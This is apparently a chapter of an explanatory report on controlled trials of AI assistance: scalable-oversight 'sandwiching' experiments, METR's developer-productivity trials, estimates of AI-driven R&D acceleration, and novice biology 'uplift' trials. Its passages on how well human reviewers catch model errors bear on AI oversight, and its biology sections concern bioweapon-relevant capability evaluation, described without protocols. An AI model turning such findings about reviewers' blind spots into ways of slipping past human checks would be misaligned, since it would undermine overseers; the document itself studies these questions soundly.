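An Anthropic experiment had the opposite result. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) studied how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021, with a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then judge how well they did. Bowman and colleagues simplified this by using multiple-choice questions, with an answer key in place of the experts.

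One task used questions from MMLU, the benchmark ChatBench is based on. In the other, participants answered questions about a 5,000-word story under a five-minute limit, which was too short to read it all. They could question the assistant however they liked in both tasks.

| | MMLU | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, answering immediately | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 66% | 67% |
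| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Participants worked hard for these scores, averaging about 11 turns of conversation per MMLU question and restarting the chat twice. They learned to trust the assistant's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked in a fresh chat whether each option was true or false and looked for contradictions. In the reading task, they asked for a quotation and then searched the story for it.

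The results come from eight people, four per task. The researchers had hired ten but dropped the best unaided performer on each task (84% and 89%) because the design requires people who know less than the model. Including them would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%, still well below the assisted scores of the other eight. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked. A person supervising a model on an unsolved problem would not have that feedback. However, participants' scores barely improved between the first and second halves.

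### Why the results differ, and what a human check is worth

In ChatBench, people using GPT-4o for maths and physics did worse than GPT-4o alone. Relative ability explains part of the contrast with Bowman and colleagues' study. Their participants were as accurate as the assistant on MMLU when it answered immediately, whereas GPT-4o was far more accurate than ChatBench's participants in maths and physics. But Bowman and colleagues' assistant was also more accurate than people on the reading task, and they still improved on its answers. They had the story in front of them and could check a quotation without already knowing the answer.

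Practice and effort probably helped too, since each participant worked through 100 questions with the assistant, compared with nine in ChatBench. ChatBench also showed that making a model answer immediately with a letter can badly understate what it knows, so a stronger test of the model alone might have shrunk the lead of the people using the assistant. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

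Many safety plans have a person approve a model's work before it takes effect. The meta-analyses suggest that as models become more accurate than the people checking them, human approval will tend to lower average accuracy. The check can still be worth keeping, because average accuracy weights all mistakes equally. The woman in the invented example rejected 14 right answers and caught 9 wrong ones. If a wrong rejection wastes a few minutes and a wrong approval could cause a disaster, her review is well worth having. But she still let through 21 of the 30 errors, so she can't be relied on to stop any particular one.

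Researchers can measure directly whether people trust a model at the right moments by planting errors in its suggestions. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors worked through six invented cases with optional help from ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those offered suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors still did significantly worse than those offered error-free ones.

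A check that works in an experiment may also be less effective in practice. In most of the reliance experiments above, about half of the advice was wrong. A reviewer who sees one error in a thousand may stop looking for them, so a realistic test would need errors to be just as rare. Bowman and colleagues' assistant made many mistakes, but nobody had trained it to hide them. Even so, when participants' combined votes on MMLU gave an answer the maximum confidence of 99%, that answer was right only 81% of the time.

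## Experiments at work: METR's trials with software developers

In the experiments described so far, researchers usually chose the questions, and participants had little reason to care about the answers. Software developers allow a more realistic test because they keep lists of work they intend to do anyway. In early 2025 the AI-testing organisation METR began a field experiment to test whether AI makes experienced developers faster. The question matters for safety because AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones. If AI greatly speeds up that work, dangerous capabilities could arrive before safeguards are ready.

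### A coin flip for every task

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They averaged five years' experience on their project, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

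Each developer supplied a list of real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. If so, they could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks they could use search engines but no generative AI. They submitted the finished work as a pull request, a proposed change that another developer usually reviews before it becomes part of the project. They then reported how long they had spent, including any revisions after the review.

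The outcome was the percentage change in time:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

If tasks take 100 minutes on average without AI and 119 minutes with it, the change is +19%.

Randomly assigning tasks suits this question better than randomly assigning people. Developers and projects differ so much that, if the developers had been split into two groups of eight, one or two unusually fast people could have determined the result. Instead, 246 tasks were randomly assigned, and each developer worked under both conditions on a familiar project. Nobody did the same task twice, so nobody could reuse a solution from the other condition.

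Having developers list the tasks before the coin flip also helped. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or pull requests, but AI can raise both counts without anyone getting more done. For example, it may write wordier code, or developers may split the same work into more pieces.

### Slower, but convinced they were faster

Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but Becker and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty because the AI group had slightly harder tasks by chance, judging by the developers' own forecasts.

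| Estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The developers' forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. But since they did each task only once, they never saw how long it would have taken under the other condition. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the study, said in IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* that it had not explained the gap between felt and measured speed. The same article quotes a participant, Quentin Anthony, who suggested that pressing a button that might solve the whole problem is more fun than working through it, even if the button rarely works.

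The developers reported their own times and knew when they were using AI, which could have biased their reports. But they believed AI had made them faster, so any bias would more likely have hidden a slowdown than created one. Becker and colleagues also found similar slowdowns with other outcome measures. The small sample is a bigger concern, and the lower end of the confidence interval for the slowdown is close to zero.

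### What the recordings and interviews added

Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds, then analysed the 74 tasks with usable recordings. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for replies and reviewing the results. They were also idle somewhat more often. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting.

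The researchers also used the recordings to check whether developers had followed the rules, and found three cases of cheating in 54 recordings. In about 16% of the recorded tasks where AI was allowed, developers did not use it, so the 19% is the effect of being allowed to use AI.

In interviews, developers said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well. The researchers considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: overoptimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of those projects, unreliable AI output, and the AI's lack of unwritten knowledge. They warn that this evidence is only suggestive, because dividing 246 tasks into subsets leaves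 little data in each.

Some of the extra time may have produced benefits that the outcome measure did not capture. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI, perhaps because they took on more within each task. Some also said that working with AI took less effort.

A coding benchmark that runs automatic tests on a model's code would have missed much of this. Becker and colleagues reported early results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core code for tasks from these projects but typically left out documentation or important tests. The problem persisted in later models. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes by recent AI agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark.

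The trial provides little evidence about small new projects or unfamiliar code, where Becker and colleagues thought AI might well save a lot of time. Developers also soon replaced the tools used in the trial.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The design was the same, but the pay fell to $50 an hour. The participants submitted over 800 tasks from 143 projects. METR (2026) published the estimates in February 2026 but warned that they were unreliable.

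| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16 developers) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new recruits (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, but METR's main concern was that some developers and tasks were missing from the data. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The lower pay probably made people less willing to work without AI.

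An invented example shows how withheld tasks bias the estimate. A developer has ten tasks, each of which would take her 120 minutes without AI. With AI, eight of them would take 114 minutes each and the other two would take only 24. She is unwilling to do those two without AI, so she submits only the other eight.

| Invented example | Total time without AI | Total time with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
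| All ten tasks | 1,200 minutes | 960 minutes | 20% |
| The eight she submits | 960 minutes | 912 minutes | 5% |

The coin flip is still fair, but the trial can compare only the tasks she submits. Recruiting 1,000 more developers like her would give a very precise estimate of 5%, when the true saving is 20%.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time AI saves. This assumes that participants withheld tasks on which AI would have saved more time. That is plausible when a task takes 2 hours with AI instead of 20, but the first trial showed that developers can expect AI to speed them up when it actually slows them down. If some participants withheld tasks on which AI only feels faster, the bias is smaller than METR thinks.

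Other problems arose after the coin flip. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks if they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. The time spent on a task also became hard to define, because developers could leave an AI agent to work while they did something else. If an agent takes an hour over a task, and its user spends 10 minutes instructing and checking it and 50 minutes on another project, she could reasonably report either 10 minutes or 60.

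METR's later *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim than these data justify. It says the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration", though it also calls the trial method unreliable. In the original announcement, METR judged a speedup likely, based partly on conversations with participants, but considered the data very weak evidence of its size.

METR has considered several fixes. Shorter experiments with better pay might persuade more people to accept working without AI. Researchers could set the tasks themselves, which would stop developers from withholding tasks but make the work less realistic. They could also randomize people instead of tasks, as in the biology trial described in the next section, but a developer who refuses to give up AI for half her tasks is even less likely to risk giving it up for all of them.

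### Estimating the missing comparison

One alternative is to let everyone use AI and estimate how long the work would have taken without it. METR (2026) tried this with 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff using the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful work. The researcher then divided this estimate by the time the staff member had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message.

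The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain. In a check against 34 human estimates, the model's estimates were typically off by a factor of two or three, and mostly too high. The transcripts also cover only work that people chose to do with the agent. Someone who is four times faster for four hours of coding, but no faster in four hours of meetings, does 20 hours' worth of work in 8, an overall gain of 2.5 times.

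People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In a separate note, METR (2026) illustrates the problem with an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and she starts producing four documents and eight pull requests a day. There are three ways to measure her gain:

- Her old mix of work used to take 8 hours and now takes 6, so she is 1.33 times as fast.
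- Her new mix would have taken 12 hours without AI and takes 8 with it, so she is 1.5 times as fast.
- If the value of a day's work is √(documents × pull requests), it has risen from 4 to about 5.7, or 1.41 times.

The more AI speeds up one kind of task, the further apart these figures get. If AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one, they become 1.67, 3 and 2.24. An engineer might use AI to build a dashboard she barely needs, which would have taken her a week by hand. A transcript analysis would count it as a week's work, although it is worth much less than that to her.

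METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers directly, between February and April 2026, how AI affected the speed and value of their work. Their median estimate was that AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. For March 2025, they estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. The first trial measured a slowdown at around that time, but it had different participants and measured time rather than value.

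Survey answers like these may well be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

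### Counting what developers produce

Company records cover far more people than a trial and don't depend on anyone's memory. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

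Developers started using AI in different months. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected everyone equally, such as a holiday or a new company target. It cannot rule out that people started using AI just when they were becoming more productive for other reasons.

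Monthly pull requests per active developer a little more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written with AI. The researchers' main estimate is that AI increased output by 46%. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average increases of about 14% and 18% over the whole period since adoption, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with practice. The disagreement shows how hard the effect is to measure when nearly everyone adopts the tool.

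Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022. In older projects the increase was 12%, which was not statistically significant. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed people down on large, mature projects. Seniority is a less likely explanation for the slowdown, because junior and senior engineers at this company had similar gains. However, Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code* describes a larger study in which the productivity gains went to experienced programmers.

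The number of pull requests can be misleading, especially once it is a target. But the typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so people were not simply cutting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, although that measure misses many kinds of defect. Much of the burden fell on reviewers, whose workload doubled. As AI wrote more of the code, the share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

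In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work through to finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Many developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately, so the researchers compared each AI adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. This gives a cleaner control group, but other changes during that year could affect the comparison. As a check, they applied the same method to coding tools without AI.

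The table shows the combined effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure of output | After adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

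Demirer and colleagues argue that this is because people still have to review, combine and release the code, and AI has sped up those steps much less. They also found that in four app marketplaces, the number of new apps had generally risen but their total use had not. The additional apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. The data exclude most software that companies write for internal use, which includes much of the code behind AI research.

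### From faster programmers to faster AI research

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone have at least doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. On GitHub, lines of code rose far more than finished software, so a line of code may be worth less than it used to be.

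METR has also tried to measure the pace of AI progress inside Anthropic, spending about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* that this pace matters because it determines how quickly the risks from advanced models grow.

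METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had no comparison group, because nobody can observe the same company without AI. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but it considers that share very uncertain. Outsiders can't easily check the reasoning because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

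Anthropic's staff may also have overestimated how much AI sped them up. In informal polls, they estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's speedup does not carry over to the whole company. Even if every answer was accurate, the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

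## Does a model help novices with risky biology? Trials of uplift

AI companies and governments are particularly concerned that an AI model could guide someone with little training through making a dangerous virus. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better people do at a task with AI than with the comparison resources, usually the internet. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids the label because it implies an improvement, which studies don't always find. In the largest public laboratory trial, slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it.

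### What a virology test leaves out

Much of the concern comes from benchmark scores. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. A typical question describes the procedure, how long it took and the problem, then asks for the most likely cause. The test's makers consulted virologists and aimed for questions that a web search would not answer. According to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* (2025), virologists with PhDs averaged 22.1% in their own areas of expertise, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) reported scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models.

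A novice in a laboratory has to form the question herself, by noticing that something is wrong and working out which facts matter, and then carry out the advice with her own hands. Some of this takes tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't easily write down, such as how to tell by sight whether cells are healthy. Benchmarks may also use tidier evidence than laboratories produce. Partly because existing tests rely on images selected for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of everyday results, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduced a test of 100 routine tasks, but this test still measures only the AI's performance.

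A trial adds novices and a comparison group. A model provides no uplift if it gives a novice excellent advice that she could have found in a video.

### Attack plans on paper, 2024

The first controlled studies assessed only written plans. RAND, an American research institute, asked 15 teams to plan a biological attack and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. RAND found no significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were (p = 0.64, above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance), according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). But with 15 teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect.

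OpenAI's study of GPT-4 was bigger, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students. Graders scored their written answers out of ten. GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies used models from 2023, and neither included practical laboratory work. The few earlier studies that did were short or had at most ten participants.

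### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the practical work directly. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, and 81% were undergraduates. All had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

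Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone and received goals and safety training but no instructions. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a low-risk virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Together, these tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The preregistered primary outcome was completing all three.

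Firewalls blocked the internet group's access to chatbots and to AI summaries in search results. Neither group could message anyone for help or study the tasks at home. In an exit survey, four people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

Participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who judged their work did not. Two couriers collected the samples under code names, and the team mixed the groups' samples together before testing them. This blinding also guarded against bias when the researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production after the study ended. They did not yet know who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen a mark that favoured either one.

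### What nine successes can show

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is one success rate divided by the other, was

(4/77) / (5/76) ≈ 0.79.

The ratio's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut a novice's chance of finishing by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. For example, true rates of 4% without models and 10% with them are barely compatible with these counts. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. If one more person with models had finished, and one fewer without them, the ratio would have been 1.23.

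The trial was not small by the standards of the field, but far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. They had assumed that 18.8% of people would finish without models and 40.4% with them, or about 14 and 31 people in groups of this size. A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few people finishing, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By a standard formula, 90% power to detect that effect would require roughly 440 people in each group.

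The trial gives better evidence of how many novices can do this work than of how much the models helped. Four successes out of 77 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 13% for the success rate with models, far below what most specialists had predicted. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

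| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because they no longer remember how hard the work is for a beginner. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups of forecasters could be due to chance.

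The result didn't reassure most forecasters much. They had also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also predicted that 7% of people with models would succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial. Half of the forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%, a surprisingly narrow range given how much uncertainty the trial left.

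### Signs of a smaller effect

More people completed the individual tasks, so those results depend less on chance. The last two tasks in this table were not part of the core sequence.

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring liquids accurately (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
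| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

People with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant when all participants were counted. The closest was growing cells (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded at that task, against 63% of those without, and this difference was significant (p = 0.025). It is weak evidence, because with several tasks and two ways of deciding whom to count, one such result could arise by chance. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

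Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a single statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' ability. They estimated that AI models multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range if the statistical model's assumptions are right. (The upper limit matches the one for the main result by coincidence.) If 20% of novices can complete a task with the internet, the best estimate for novices with models is 28%, but anything from 15% to 52% is plausible. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is better as a guide for the next trial than as a finding.

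When the tasks were split into smaller steps, people with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 steps. The steps come in sequence, so a group that starts better will tend to lead at every later step too, which makes this weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. An analysis of how far each person got avoids that problem, and it estimated an 81% to 96% probability that models helped, depending on the task. Getting further without finishing could still matter for safety, because someone who has nearly finished after eight weeks might succeed after twelve, while someone who never worked out how to begin probably would not.

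Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people in the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. The loss of confidence among participants with models is almost the reverse of METR's first software trial, in which developers still believed after the study that AI had sped them up. One possible reason is that failure is easier to recognize in a laboratory than in a coding project, for example when cells die.

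### Wrong advice before the practical work began

In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and from RAND re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks. They challenged one reading of the trial, that models know the theory but cannot teach the hands-on skill. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans focused on choosing the right components from a supplied list, an early part of the DNA task that people could do entirely on a computer and where a model should be most useful.

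The original analysis suggested that this step had gone well. Of the 60 people with models who ordered supplies, 56 had ordered the right ones, yet only 12 completed the task. The difficulty therefore seemed to lie in the practical work. But many of those 56 had ordered several components, including wrong ones. The notebooks showed what they actually used in their last attempt:

| Stage reached | People with models |
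|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Ordered supplies | 60 |
| Used the right components | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

Only 29 of the 56 people had any chance of succeeding at the practical stage, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, had already told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

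The 41% figure may overstate how well novices in general would do. The people who chose correctly despite bad advice may have been the most careful, and the others might have failed the lab work anyway. The internet group completed the DNA task at about the same rate as the group with models. Bad advice may explain why the models didn't help, but there is little sign that it left people worse off than searching the web would have.

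### Similar models, but on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a seemingly opposite result. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models. They gave 57 novices questions from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all of which people in the laboratory trial could also use.

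Ten participants with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered mostly written questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer tasks, usually one each. The researchers randomly assigned who in this second group could use the models.

The headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. That is still a large gain for novices with models, although they got most of the answers wrong. On the Virology Capabilities Test, people with models scored 28%, compared with 5% for people using only the internet.

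Four of the benchmarks had scores from experts who had not used AI, and novices with models outscored the experts on three of them. The table shows three of these four benchmarks. Its scores for models alone are those of o3 in the first row (from the test's original study), the average model in the second, and the best model in the third.

| Benchmark | Novices with models | Experts without models | Models alone |
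|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 28% | 22% | 44% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41% | 31% | 41% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25% | 33% | 49% |

The comparison with experts is not quite fair, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The comparison with the best model alone, in the last column, matters more. On most benchmarks the model scored higher alone than novices did with its help, as also happened on ChatBench's maths and physics questions. An exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, on which people with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that conversation with a model is most valuable on less structured questions. But a few participants had found questions from this benchmark posted in full online, which might also explain the result.

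### Why the models could help on a test but not in a laboratory

A benchmark question includes a complete description of the problem, but novices in the laboratory had to describe the problem themselves. Many people in the Oxford medical trial went wrong at this step.

The internet was also more useful in the laboratory. The virology questions were designed to be hard to answer with a web search, so people without models were bound to score badly, but anyone can watch a video of someone growing cells. One of Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks supports this explanation. On a long virology design task, both groups received the key scientific paper, and the models' advantage disappeared. People scored 53% with models and 58% without them. The researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, so the evidence is imperfect, but it suggests that much of the models' benefit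 on the other tests came from finding information that people could not find themselves.

There is also a statistical reason. Suppose a project has two steps at a desk and one at a lab bench. Novices using only the internet get each desk step right half the time and the bench step right a quarter of the time. Access to a model raises their success rate on each desk step to 70% but doesn't change it on the bench step.

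| Invented example | Desk step 1 | Desk step 2 | Bench step | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 50% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| With models | 70% | 70% | 25% | 12% |

The models have nearly doubled the number of people who finish. In groups the size of those in the laboratory trial, about nine people would finish with a model and five without, a difference that would usually not be statistically significant. So the models could be substantially better at desk-based tasks, and even help people complete the whole project, without the trial detecting it.

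Mistakes are also more serious in a laboratory. Participants with models who said they were 100% certain of an answer were right about 45% of the time. A wrong answer on a test loses one question, but in a laboratory it might lead someone to spend a week on a plan that can't work.

### Would more skilled users have succeeded?

The most common objection concerns elicitation, which means getting a model to do its best work. If novices used the models badly, a trial with novices underestimates what the models make possible. There is some evidence that they did. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, though a photograph is an obvious way to ask whether cells look healthy, and some hardly used the models at all. In the computer study, models alone often outscored the people using them, and people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

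The simplest reply is that the trial was partly meant to measure novices' skill with models, since a capability they cannot access does not help them. This reply holds if the results are read as a description of 2025, but not if they are read as a forecast. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, acknowledges in his METR article that outsiders may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. A determined attacker also has more than four hours to learn how to use a model.

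Another reply is that people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, and neither were those who uploaded more images. But the odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. People who were struggling may also have asked the models more questions, which would hide any benefit.

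Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis complicates the objection because it found problems with both the users' prompts and the models' answers. Mid-2025 models gave much less reliable advice when the prompt was poor. Models that handle vague questions better could therefore reduce the elicitation problem even if users' prompts don't improve. A trial could separate the two causes by giving a third group intensive training, with examples from laboratory work. If that group did no better than people with basic training, the models would be more likely to be the problem.

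### Novices or experts?

Some critics think these trials study the wrong people, because past biological attacks were not the work of complete beginners. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with scientific training, and the FBI concluded that an American biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001. People like this may need help with only one or two steps, and they know enough to ask good questions and spot bad answers. They would probably benefit from a new model before novices did, so companies that wait for novices to succeed may recognise the risk too late.

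The case for studying novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one person in a million would attempt an attack if they could. That makes 100 people among 100 million untrained adults but only 0.1 among 100,000 trained biologists. If an untrained attacker succeeds one time in 10,000 and a trained one succeeds one time in 10, each group contributes 0.01 expected successful attacks. In this example, novices contribute more of the risk than experts only if trained attackers are less than 1,000 times as likely to succeed. Trials can help to estimate that gap, but they can't show whether the wish to attack is equally common in both groups.

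The limited evidence suggests that models do help experts, at least on written tasks. In OpenAI's 2024 study, biologists' accuracy improved more than three times as much as students', though neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic has since reported expert trials in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In a 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with the model scored almost twice as high on a virus reconstruction planning exercise as those with only the internet. The 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview reports average scores of 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 without, but graders did not consider even the best plans fully workable. The companies were testing their own products, and the tests measured planning, which is also where models helped novices most.

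A laboratory trial with experts would be more convincing but harder to run. Righetti writes in his METR article that expert teams are hard to recruit, success is hard to define when the research is new, and the work needs closer oversight. Experts also differ from each other far more than novices do. One might be a postdoctoral researcher with three years' experience and another a professor with twenty, so chance could easily make one group stronger. A within-subjects design, in which each expert works both with and without a model, would reduce this problem.

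### Larger studies and newer models

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, addressed the problem of small samples by testing 527 non-experts. Participants wrote plans for fictional attacks in four fields (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, or CBRN), and some participants used an unreleased AI model. At least four experts graded each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. Every plan gets a score, so every participant adds information and the study does not depend on a few rare successes. But nobody carries out the plans, so the study relies on the graders' judgment of whether they would work.

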